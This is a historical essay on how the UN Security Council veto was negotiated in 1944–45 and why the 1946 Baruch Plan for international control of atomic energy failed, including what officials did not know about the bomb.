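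Under Pasvolsky's compromise, a great power would lose its vote on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes but keep it on any use of force. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill put this to Stalin at Yalta, in the Crimea, on 6 February 1945, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted it the next day. At the same meeting the Soviet Union pressed for extra seats in the assembly, and the Americans and British agreed to support seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia, now Belarus. James thinks the governments traded concessions on so many issues that perhaps none of them wanted the Charter exactly as it turned out.

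### What the veto covers

Article 27 sets the voting rule but never uses the word "veto". In the 1945 text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 27*, every decision needed seven of the eleven votes. Whether those seven had to include particular members depended on the subject.

| Subject of the decision | Votes needed in 1945 | Could one permanent member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure, such as the agenda or inviting a state to speak | Any seven | No |
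| Peaceful settlement, such as an investigation or a recommendation | Seven, including every permanent member not party to the dispute | Yes, unless it was a party, in which case it had to abstain |
| Enforcement, such as sanctions or military action | Seven, including all five permanent members | Yes, even if the action was against itself |

A permanent member of the Security Council cannot veto an investigation into its own dispute, but it can veto punishment for starting a war. Suppose the Soviet Union and Turkey disagree over shipping through the Turkish straits. The Soviet delegate must abstain when the Council votes on whether to investigate, although France or China could still veto the investigation. If the Soviet Union then attacks Turkey, its delegate may vote on whether to punish the Soviet Union and can block the punishment alone.

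The five permanent members needed two more votes to pass a decision. Five of the six elected members could also block any decision by voting together, but a permanent member could do it alone.

### The smaller states object

At San Francisco, delegates proposed hundreds of amendments to the Dumbarton Oaks text. Herbert Vere Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, was the leading critic of the veto. He was willing to accept a veto over military action, because the great powers would have to do the fighting. But James quotes him as saying, "What we object to is a veto on a talking match."

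*Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable from Australia's two chief delegates to their government, describes the first committee debate, on 17 May. New Zealand asked the four governments that sponsored the conference to explain which decisions the Yalta formula covered. Only Britain answered, and its delegate thought a single power could not block an inquiry into a dispute. Evatt replied that on a strict reading a single power could. One great power with no stake in a quarrel could prevent mediation even if the other ten Council members and both parties wanted it. Fourteen countries supported him, among them Canada, Belgium, Brazil and Egypt. Only the four sponsors and five other states, including Ukraine and Byelorussia, opposed him.

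The committee appointed a subcommittee to clear up the doubts, and the Soviet representative suggested that its other members put their questions in writing. The Australians drafted fifteen, and the list sent to the sponsors on 22 May grew into what delegates called the "23 Questions". The sponsors took more than two weeks to reply because the questions had exposed a disagreement among them. According to the Forde and Evatt cable of 4 June, the Soviet ambassador told the other powers on 1 June that Moscow believed the veto covered even the discussion of a dispute, although the State Department had said publicly in March that it did not.

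Harry Hopkins, once Roosevelt's closest aide, was in Moscow to negotiate over Poland and raised the matter with Stalin on 6 June. James describes how Stalin asked Molotov what the issue was, as if he had never heard of it, then called it insignificant and accepted the American position. Edward Stettinius, who had succeeded Hull and led the American delegation, believed that the conference would have ended without a United Nations if Stalin had backed Molotov. The Press Association's *Veto on Discussion* reported that the mood in San Francisco changed to "enthusiasm and hope".

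In their answer, published on 8 June, the sponsors said that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute or hearing the parties. But the permanent members would have to agree to an investigation or any later step, because an investigation might begin a "chain of events" that ended in the use of force. This was a reasonable argument for caution, but it could justify a veto over almost anything, since nearly every step the Council takes might lead to another. The sponsors added that the veto was not new, and it was true that permanent members of the League's Council had always had one, but so had all its other members.

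Question 19 was who would decide whether a matter was procedural. The sponsors thought the problem would seldom arise, and said that if it did, the permanent members would have to agree on the answer. A permanent member could therefore veto the claim that a proposal was procedural and then veto the proposal itself, which lawyers call the double veto.

Evatt knew he would lose. His cable of 11 June, *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), explained that any change to the Dumbarton Oaks voting text needed a two-thirds majority and that most countries would yield "under great pressure". He meant to force a vote anyway, to put the objection on record without endangering the Charter. His acting prime minister, Ben Chifley, had warned in *Chifley to Forde and Evatt* (1945) that a deadlock would cancel out what Australia had gained elsewhere. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, applied some of the pressure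 dramatically. He told the committee that it could go home and say it had defeated the veto, but would also have to say it had torn up the Charter, and then he ripped his copy to pieces.

Australia's amendment would have removed the veto from mediation and conciliation. It lost by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions and five delegations absent, according to the cable Evatt sent a few minutes later. Belgium and Canada, which had spoken for his position in May, abstained. Evatt called the result "remarkable evidence of general approval". That was an exaggeration, since only ten of the fifty delegations had voted with him, but the abstentions do suggest that many delegations disliked the veto more than they were prepared to show. Even if all twenty abstaining and absent delegations had voted with Australia, the amendment would have had thirty votes to twenty, short of the two-thirds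 it needed. The committee then approved the voting rule by thirty votes to two, with fifteen abstentions and only Colombia and Cuba against.

### What smaller states and private groups won

The Latin American governments had more success because they found a way around the veto instead of attacking it. Under the draft, a regional organisation needed the Council's approval to use force, so one permanent member could have stopped the countries of the Americas from defending each other. Harold Stassen, another American delegate, suggested adding a right of self-defence, and Stettinius persuaded the Soviets to accept it. Article 51 now preserves the right of "individual or collective self-defense" after an armed attack, so a state under attack and its allies need not wait for the Council. Washington Monthly reports that John Foster Dulles, who had first opposed the regional approach, later said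 that NATO might never have existed without it.

Private organisations had influenced the Charter well before the San Francisco conference. The Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, founded by the historian James Shotwell, published a report that van der Merwe and Hadshar identify as the basis of the State Department's proposal for Dumbarton Oaks. At San Francisco, private groups secured references to human rights and a mention of education, which gave the UN a role in education. They also secured Article 71, which lets the UN's Economic and Social Council consult non-governmental organisations. Mitoma, a scholar of cultural studies, traces Article 68 to the wartime campaign of Shotwell's Commission. That article required the UN to set up a human rights commission, whose first task was to draft an international bill of rights.

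Delegates ignored these groups on security, the veto and the future of colonies. The State Department had also chosen which groups to invite, and left out both the isolationists and the supporters of world government. So none of the groups that won additions to the Charter had come to overturn its design.

### Publicity and intercepted cables

The Philadelphia delegates had kept the public out until they finished, but the American government spent months promoting the Charter while it was still a draft. In late 1944 the State Department sent the Dumbarton Oaks text to more than 1.25 million people. The American Legion's commander wrote to 12,000 local posts in support, and the Woodrow Wilson Foundation nearly bankrupted itself mailing out free copies. The share of Americans who had heard of Dumbarton Oaks rose from 43 per cent in December to only 60 per cent in March. Support for the San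 Francisco conference reached 80 per cent after Yalta.

The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 in July 1945. David Scheffer, in *How the UN Charter Can Help Guide a Polarized World*, attributes the margin to the year of groundwork in local communities. The groundwork probably helped, but the polls cannot separate its effect from the effects of the war or Roosevelt's decision to put leading Republicans in the delegation. The veto also won votes. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, the most influential of those Republicans, was "thrilled" by how conservative it was. Lodge's grandson, by then a senator too, said his grandfather would have approved of this treaty.

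About 2,300 journalists came to San Francisco. At first the American delegates refused to brief them while the Soviets talked freely, and newspapers criticised the United States for being too hard on its ally. The Americans then began to brief reporters regularly and leak to them, and the coverage improved.

American intelligence was meanwhile reading other delegations' diplomatic cables. Van der Merwe and Hadshar say this gave the United States "a decent edge", because its negotiators knew other governments' views and reservations. This probably helped most with wavering smaller states. It does little to explain the Soviet concession on discussion, which Hopkins got from Stalin in person. The Soviet Union also had its own sources inside the American delegation.

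### Was the veto inevitable?

Van der Merwe and Hadshar give several reasons for thinking the veto was nearly inevitable. The sponsors of the draft Charter could block amendments to it. Congress insisted that the United States have a veto, and the Soviet Union would have had to get one too. Governments also expected the UN to have a serious military force, which made losing a vote more alarming.

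James argues that the number, holders and scope of the vetoes were "anything but inevitable". Roosevelt for a time wanted a sixth permanent seat, for Brazil, while Stalin would have preferred only two, for the Soviet Union and the United States. The scope of the veto remained unsettled from the first American drafts until the last weeks of the San Francisco conference. The leaders of all four powers wanted a veto, so James also rejects the common story that Stalin forced it on a reluctant Roosevelt.

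This last point counts against the idea that the Charter could have had no veto. James agrees that the UN could not have existed without at least three vetoes, for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, so the two accounts disagree less than James's title implies. The ratification rule also supports them here, because the Charter could not take effect until all five permanent members had ratified it, and each could therefore have blocked a Charter without a veto. The Philadelphia framers could leave Rhode Island out and still have a union, but a security organisation without the United States or the Soviet Union would have repeated the League's failure.

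There is a much stronger case that the veto's scope could have been different. The plan that Roosevelt approved in February 1944 did not include the veto over investigations and recommendations that Evatt attacked in 1945. The Senate mainly feared that the United States would be dragged into a war, and a veto limited to enforcement would have addressed that fear. It is less clear whether Stalin would have accepted that limit. He gave up the veto over discussion easily, but he had refused for months to let the Council act on disputes involving the Soviet Union without a Soviet vote.

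Van der Merwe and Hadshar also consider the broad use of the veto partly contingent, because it depended on habits that formed in the Council's first years, though they add that the Cold War made those habits fairly likely. But the sponsors had already claimed a veto over investigations, and over the question of what was procedural, in their statement of June 1945. This gave the later habits a written basis and suggests that the choice came earlier.

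Whether France would take a permanent seat was the least settled of these questions. France and China were then weaker than the other three powers, and the United States had pressed for China's seat. Before the San Francisco conference, France signalled that it would decline its seat and speak for the smaller states. Stettinius courted the French government, which was anxious about its standing and its colonies. One French diplomat cabled Paris that a veto could keep the Council "from meddling unduly in affairs which are our own". The historian Stephen Schlesinger, whom James quotes, believes that France's acceptance caused the campaign against the veto to gradually collapse. Evatt's amendment would probably have failed even with French support, but the smaller states had lost the one prospective permanent member that might have led them.

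## Why did the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

A year after the San Francisco conference, the United States asked the other permanent members of the Security Council to give up part of the veto they had just secured. This demand was new, but proposals for international control of atomic energy had circulated for two years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises seven of them, starting with one from a physicist.

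The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations before the bomb was finished. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he called for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security", but he didn't describe how control would work. Bohr left the White House believing he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt saw him mainly as a possible security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

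In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They advised sharing the science with every country, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and letting an international organisation carry out inspections. Officials did little more until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 made the weapon public.

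That November Bush proposed the first plan with stages. A UN agency would begin by spreading scientific information and would then inspect mines and factories. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. In December a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, who had planned the UN, kept Bush's stages but allowed a stage to begin before the previous one was complete. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, took this version to a conference in Moscow and left out key passages about the stages. Truman was angry, and Byrnes had to put them back. American officials were therefore quarrelling over the order of steps six months before the Soviet Union objected to it.

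In Moscow, Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) explains that, at Soviet insistence, the Commission had to answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Soviet Union had a veto there, so it could block any plan the Commission recommended.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

The United States still needed a proposal, so Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the work to five consultants. Their leader was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power agency. The others were three company executives and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory and now taught his colleagues the physics. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, recall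 that they at first expected only to list alternatives, but after a month they agreed on the essentials of a plan.

The consultants rejected a scheme in which countries would promise not to build bombs, run their own atomic plants and admit inspectors. Most of the stages needed to produce atomic power are also needed to produce a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge what the country intended to do with the product. The consultants also doubted that inspectors who only policed others' work would know enough to recognise new dangers. They therefore wanted an international body to do the dangerous work itself.

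Their Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, the mines and refineries, and every plant that could make material for a bomb. It would also do research, including on weapons. Countries could keep activities that the consultants considered safe, such as medical research and power stations running on fuel treated to make it hard to use in a bomb (a technique that later proved unreliable). The Authority would license and inspect these activities. No government would be allowed a uranium enrichment plant, so inspectors who found one could report a violation without having to establish what the plant was for.

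The Authority's plants would still have to stand in some country, whose government could seize them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a "strategic balance" between them. Suppose the Authority has comparable plants in the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and the Soviet government sends troops into the one on its territory. Everyone would see this as preparation for war. The Americans and British could then take over the plants on their own soil and start building bombs at about the same time as the Soviets. A country could still break the agreement, but the plan could remove the surprise and most of the advantage of doing so.

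The balance would have required a large concession from the United States. It already had bomb-capable plants and the Soviet Union did not, so it would have had to help put them on its main rival's territory. The consultants also left unclear whether the existing American bombs would be destroyed or handed to the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe think this vagueness was probably deliberate, because each option had influential opponents.

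### What Baruch changed

Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch resented the publication of the consultants' report and refused to be its "messenger boy". He chose most of his advisers from banking. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to continue under him, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise.

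The consultants had deliberately avoided the questions of enforcement and the veto, according to *The Manhattan Project*. But when Baruch addressed the Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said no permanent member should be able to veto it. He wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources as an early step. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies, which the Authority would license or inspect but not own.

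Some of Baruch's American critics thought he had provoked a needless dispute by insisting that no country be able to veto punishment for breaking the treaty. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the other signatories would be free to act, and even to declare war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar points. They were probably right about punishment, because no Security Council vote would have made it safe to punish a great power.

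But a permanent member's veto could also have affected how the Authority was run. The Authority would have had to decide where to build plants, whom to license and where to send inspectors, and the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted on all of it. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that the controlling organisation would probably be American in practice. The veto was the only formal protection the Soviet Union had in such a body. Baruch then told the American public so often how much the issue mattered that he left himself little room to compromise.

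### The order of steps

Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union on 19 June by proposing a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would pass its own laws to punish violators, so the Soviet government would be responsible for punishing Soviet violations. Two committees would then discuss the exchange of information and ways to enforce the ban, and the Security Council veto would apply throughout. Wu quotes a historian who considered this "no plan at all" because it set out principles with few means of carrying them out.

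The US and Soviet governments both said they wanted to eliminate atomic weapons under some kind of international control. They disagreed about the order of the steps, which mattered because either government might abandon the agreement halfway.

| Step | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up | If the agreement collapses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| American order, early | Some secret theory | Secrecy about its uranium, and later its plants | The United States has its bombs and a better list of targets |
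| American order, middle | Legal ownership of mines and plants that remain on its soil | Control of its mines and plants | The United States can take its plants back and may still have its bombs |
| American order, end | Its bombs | The option of building any | The two are closer to level, though Americans have more experience |
| Soviet order, early | All its bombs | A promise that nobody can yet check | The United States has to rebuild, while the Soviet Union may have a secret programme |
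| Soviet order, later | Secrecy about its plants | Whatever inspection it has agreed not to veto | The Soviet Union can block inspection after the United States has disarmed |

The sequence of steps that the United States proposed began with concessions that the Soviet Union could never take back. If the Authority's geologists mapped the Soviet uranium deposits and the Americans then withdrew, they would still know where the uranium was. But the United States could stop sharing information and resume control of its factories. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both, after which "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game". Zaidi and Dafoe call this American power to back out a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would have kept it under Baruch's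 plan, which abolished the veto that all five permanent members had.

Soviet secrecy also had a military purpose. In these years several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and they could have used inspectors' reports to choose targets. Inspection thorough enough to reassure American officials would probably have looked to Soviet leaders like preparation for an attack.

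This problem predated Baruch. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* distinguished steps that had to follow a fixed order for the plan to work from those whose order affected only whether governments would accept it. Control of raw materials had to come first. The consultants left nearly everything else to negotiation, including when the United States would hand over its bombs, and Acheson's committee stressed that the plan set no date for the country to stop making them. The consultants also assured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons, because many of the atomic facilities would be on its soil. The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read it too. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party newspaper, later asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the process.

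Washington could not accept the Soviet order of steps either. The Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and American officials relied on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet forces in Europe. After destroying its stockpile, the United States would still have known how to build more bombs, but it would have had to build them in the open, while a closed country could work in secret.

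An example with invented numbers shows how much depended on trust. Suppose each government values a completed agreement at 20. If the other side quits halfway, a government loses 10 if it has kept its main protection and 40 if it has already given it up. Let *p* be the chance that the other side carries the agreement through. A government that still has its protection gains by joining if 20*p* > 10(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above one-third. A government that has given it up gains only if 20*p* > 40(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two-thirds.

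The American order of steps let the United States keep its protection and exposed the Soviet Union, and the Soviet order did the reverse. If each side gave the other an even chance of keeping its word, the exposed side would have refused under either order. A mixed order that limited each side's possible loss to 15 would have required a *p* of only about 0.43, so both could have signed. For example, the United States might have stopped making bombs on the day the survey of Soviet uranium began. But if trust was close to zero, or if one government did not value the agreement at all, no order would have worked.

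The Philadelphia delegates had an easier task than the Baruch Plan's negotiators when they protected the slave trade in exchange for federal power over shipping laws, because both halves of that bargain were in one document and took effect together. Atomic control would have taken years to set up, and each side had to worry about what the other might do in the meantime.

### The vote of December 1946

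In July, Gromyko rejected the American proposals both as a whole and in their separate parts. In October, the Commission's scientists reported that they had found no scientific reason to think effective control was technologically impossible. The Soviet member called this conclusion hypothetical because it rested on the limited information the Americans had released. By late December, the Commission had a report ready that included most of what Baruch wanted.

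Accounts of the vote disagree. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council and call the Soviet and Polish abstentions an effective veto. Williams (2005) writes in *The Quick and the Dead* that the Commission approved the plan on 31 December and that the Soviet Union opposed it in the Council. According to *Atomic Energy Commission* (1947), the Commission consisted of the Council's members plus Canada, which may explain why people confuse the two bodies.

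The Commission approved the report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, gave the same count in the New York Herald Tribune and called the result a "historic agreement". The date of 31 December, which the Department of Energy's history also gives, is that of the letter sending the report to the Security Council. The letter was on the agenda of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) on 14 February, more than six weeks after the vote.

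The abstentions did not act as a veto either, and the report went forward. Australia had suggested that the two opponents abstain and say which passages they objected to. Gromyko objected that the report placed atomic control outside the Security Council system and that its treatment of the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter. He also argued that a ban on atomic weapons should come first, so after six months of talks the two sides still disagreed about the first step.

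The plan stalled because it needed the Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could veto. In March 1947 the Council sent the problem back to the Commission, which rejected twelve Soviet amendments that year. The Soviet Union did not use its veto until the summer of 1948, when it blocked a resolution approving all three of the Commission's reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority plan by forty votes to six, with four abstentions, but had no power to impose it. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

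### What Stalin wanted

Gromyko's refusals don't show whether Stalin would have accepted different terms. Stalin made atomic policy himself, and historians have fewer records of it than of the American debate. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines some of the cables Stalin and Molotov exchanged in late 1946.

The cables show that the Soviet position on inspection shifted somewhat. In October Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov and Lavrentii Beria, another senior official, that the Soviet Union was in a weak position because it seemed to oppose any inspection. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov suggested that the Soviet Union propose permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. But these bodies would belong to the Security Council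 system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Holloway does not think the cables show that Stalin wanted an agreement, or even thought one possible. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. He also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and criticising Baruch while offering a coherent alternative served that purpose. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

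Gromyko's recollection is the best evidence that no American offer would have succeeded after Hiroshima, though it came late and from a man who had defended Soviet policy all his life. He also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If so, Stalin's refusal depended partly on what he expected from the Americans.

### How serious were the Americans?

Stalin had some grounds for that expectation. During the negotiations, Congress forbade sharing industrial atomic information with other countries until Congress itself declared that effective safeguards existed. Williams quotes Baruch as saying that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it", because it had the bomb and the Soviets did not. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda. They also cite a historian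 who thinks Baruch may have designed his plan as propaganda from the start.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the consultants who wrote the original scheme were sincere. The government that adopted it was divided, and many of its supporters were half-hearted. Oppenheimer later called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). This seems fairer than calling it a hoax, since Baruch's team would probably have accepted Soviet agreement on American terms. But they preferred no deal to a worse one because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades.

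One lesson Zaidi and Dafoe draw from the American side is that support for a radical scheme can be broad but fragile. Fear of the bomb and memories of the war briefly made it respectable to suggest that an international body should own mines inside sovereign states. But people backed the idea for different reasons and changed their minds easily. Stimson at first wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its political system in exchange for atomic information. In September 1945, shortly before he retired, he dropped that condition and urged a direct agreement. Byrnes turned to international control after finding that the bomb did not make the Soviets more accommodating. In one poll that September, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the bomb's secret, although 90 per cent thought the United States couldn't keep it for long. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring reduced support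 among both the public and officials.

Secrecy was also a problem. The delegates at Philadelphia kept the public out but all heard the same debates, whereas in Washington General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, could keep information from the people making policy. He won arguments by pointing out how little his opponents knew, and secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and other scientists from openly challenging his forecast of a long American monopoly. Roosevelt and Churchill had also made a secret agreement on atomic cooperation that Truman did not know about when he took office. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend drawing on a wide range of views before expanding secrecy, though they accept that secrecy sometimes lets leaders make peace offers that a hostile public would punish.

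They also warn against seeing a grand strategy in what was mostly improvisation. In November 1945 Bush complained that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". Byrnes created Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy away from Congress. Scientists who might have examined the international plan spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme. Truman gave Baruch power over policy to satisfy Congress, and soon regretted it.

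### Could it have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe believe that a clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have produced an agreement. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Any sequence of steps toward control would have favoured one side, inspection threatened Soviet security, and neither government wanted control enough to take a serious risk for it. The two governments were also quarrelling over Eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey. Even a signed agreement might have collapsed, because monitoring was difficult. They suggest that much larger changes might have allowed the plan to succeed, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, the two countries having equal forces, or leaders caring far more about a distant arms race.

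The weakness in this argument is that the causes were not independent. Americans were reluctant to give up the bomb partly because they distrusted Stalin, and he wanted a bomb partly because the Americans had one. An early gesture that reduced the distrust might have weakened several causes at once. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge this, and they warn that the whole episode is in some ways a single observation.

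The most obvious changes to Baruch's terms, keeping the veto and halting bomb production early, would have met two of the Soviet Union's main objections and given Stalin less excuse to refuse. Summerscales says the Soviets were cautiously interested in the consultants' version, which did not mention the veto. But that version also began with the Soviet Union's raw materials and required it to admit foreigners to its mines and plants. Stalin was hostile to foreign missions of any kind, and by the spring of 1946 his own programme was well under way, so better terms would have tested his intentions but probably would not have changed them.

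Bohr's proposal had an advantage over all the later ones because it came in 1944, when there were no bombs to give up, no argument about which side should disarm first, and Stalin had not yet ordered his crash programme. Soviet intelligence was already collecting information on the American project, so telling Stalin that it existed would have revealed little. But Roosevelt told him nothing, and Truman avoided a clear disclosure at the Potsdam conference in July 1945.

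Oppenheimer later thought the United States should have approached top Soviet leaders directly instead of relying on UN committees. An approach in 1944 would have had the best chance. Even so, Bohr had no answer to the problem of inspection, and Stalin would have had to believe that an ally with a lead in the most powerful weapon ever made would agree not to use it.

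## What did the framers not know, and would knowing have changed the result?

Roosevelt and Truman kept the bomb secret from Stalin, who found out anyway, and from most of the people who wrote the UN Charter. A few officials in Washington could have told the delegates at San Francisco about it. The consultants who designed the Atomic Development Authority relied on a technical fix that other physicists could have warned them about. But nobody could have told the delegates at Philadelphia that the cotton gin, invented six years later, would make growing cotton with slave labour far more profitable.

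Framers may lack information because someone withheld it, because nobody had yet done the research, or because nobody could have foreseen it. Disclosure solves the first problem and research solves the second, but for the third, framers can only try to write rules that will still work when something unforeseen happens. The missing information may also have made no difference, because framers who know more may still make the same decision if it serves their interests.

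### The bomb and the Charter

On 25 April 1945, the day the San Francisco conference opened, Stimson briefed Truman on the atomic bomb. Truman had been president for thirteen days. As a senator, he had accepted an assurance that the project must stay secret from him (Stimson, 1947, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*). Stimson told him that within four months the United States would probably have a weapon that could destroy a city, and that controlling it would require rights of inspection that nobody had ever contemplated. He added that it would be unrealistic for the country's leaders to approach any world peace organisation without taking the weapon into account (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

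The delegates did so anyway, and signed the Charter about three weeks before the first atomic test. Dulles, who had advised the American delegation, later said that "none of us knew of the atomic bomb" and called the result "a pre-atomic-age charter" that was obsolete before it came into force. Responsible Statecraft's *'A tragic illusion'* (2020) dates the remark to 1953. It probably comes from *U. S. Constitution and U. N. Charter* (Dulles, 1953), his address to the American Bar Association in Boston on 26 August. The question of revising the Charter was due to come up in 1955, which may have given him a reason to stress its age.

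The claim that "none of us" knew about the bomb was true of most delegates but not of every government. Stalin had known about British bomb research since September 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), and by September 1943 Roosevelt knew that Soviet spies had penetrated the American project.

Dulles believed that delegates who knew of the bomb would have made the disarmament provisions "far more emphatic and realistic", but he didn't say they would have dropped the veto. Article 26 leaves it to the Security Council to draw up plans to regulate armaments, so firmer wording might still have left the limits to a body in which any of five states could block them.

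Events after Hiroshima provide a rough test of whether knowing about the bomb would have changed the UN Charter. The United States deposited its ratification on 8 August, two days after the bombing, and the Charter took effect unchanged on 24 October (Sharei, *Reviving Article 109*). In London at the start of September, Stettinius said he did not expect the bomb to lead to any alterations (Gisborne Herald, *Under Discussion*, 1945). But in a letter to the New York Times that October, Albert Einstein, Senator William Fulbright and the former Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts called the Charter "a tragic illusion" and asked for a federal constitution of the world.

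This is weak evidence, because governments find it much harder to reopen a signed text than to adjust a draft. The Baruch negotiations are a better guide. By 1946 every government knew about the bomb, and the Soviet Union held on to its veto as firmly as before. The United States wanted to set the veto aside for atomic violations, but only under a plan that protected its own lead. In the spring of 1945, news of the bomb would probably have made both governments want a veto more. It might still have changed other parts of the Charter, where the delegates could have included an atomic energy commission instead of leaving the General Assembly to create one seven months later.

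Truman also had good reasons not to tell fifty delegations about the bomb. It was untested, Stimson still had "a lingering doubt" about whether it would work, and the United States was at war with Japan. But these reasons don't explain why the officials who knew about both the bomb and the Charter did so little to connect them.

Roosevelt and Bush discussed "after-war control" of the atom as early as October 1941, but nothing followed, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. In September 1944 Bush learned that Roosevelt had been negotiating postwar atomic policy with Churchill without his American experts. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush feared that a British and American attempt to keep the bomb to themselves would provoke a secret Soviet effort and lead to a clash, "say 20 years from now". On 19 July 1945, three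 days after the first test, he and Conant gave the Interim Committee, a group of officials advising Stimson, a tentative paper on atomic control within the UN. The committee's notes (Interim Committee, 1945) record that everyone, including Bush and Conant, agreed to postpone the matter until after the Potsdam conference.

### How many bombs were there?

American officials also withheld facts from one another. In January 1946, military planners chose seventeen Soviet cities as targets for 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the country had about seven bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe say in one passage that the planners thought the Air Corps would need all 196, and in another that the planners assumed it had them. Either way, the planners had little idea of the real number. None of the bases they meant to use had loading pits or storage for atomic bombs.

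The Joint Chiefs of Staff officially complained that Groves was keeping intelligence from them. Truman didn't know how many bombs he had in 1946, and was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. He had therefore approved an offer to give up the American arsenal after a long process without knowing how large the arsenal was.

A correct count might have changed the American position, but not necessarily towards agreement. A president who believed he had nearly two hundred bombs could stop making more and still feel safe, while one who knew he had seven would be reluctant to stop, even though an early halt in production was one of the concessions that might have tested Stalin's intentions. But he would also have less reason to think his bombs would intimidate anyone. Telling Stalin the number would have been riskier still, because it would have shown him how little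 the United States could do if he attacked.

### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

The date of the first Soviet test mattered to the Baruch negotiations because the longer the United States kept its monopoly on the bomb, the less it would lose by refusing a deal. If the monopoly would last twenty years, it could wait. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The forecasts below come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Zaidi and Dafoe, and Steury's 2005 CIA study, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

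| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Others could catch up within four years | By September 1948 |
| Groves | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | Fifteen to twenty years, probably twenty | 1960–65 |
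| Senator Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps two years to "work out this atom science" | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| CIA analysts | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–53 |
| CIA analysts | August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" do it, according to the defence website War on the Rocks.

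Gordin, a historian of science, notes that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer wait for the Soviet bomb and to be further from the truth. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust had bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium and that the factories had been hard to build. Both obstacles did slow the Soviet programme. But Groves underestimated what Stalin could do by starving the civilian economy, stripping factories from occupied Europe and searching all of Central Asia for ore. He also seems to have ignored espionage, although he knew more about it than anyone.

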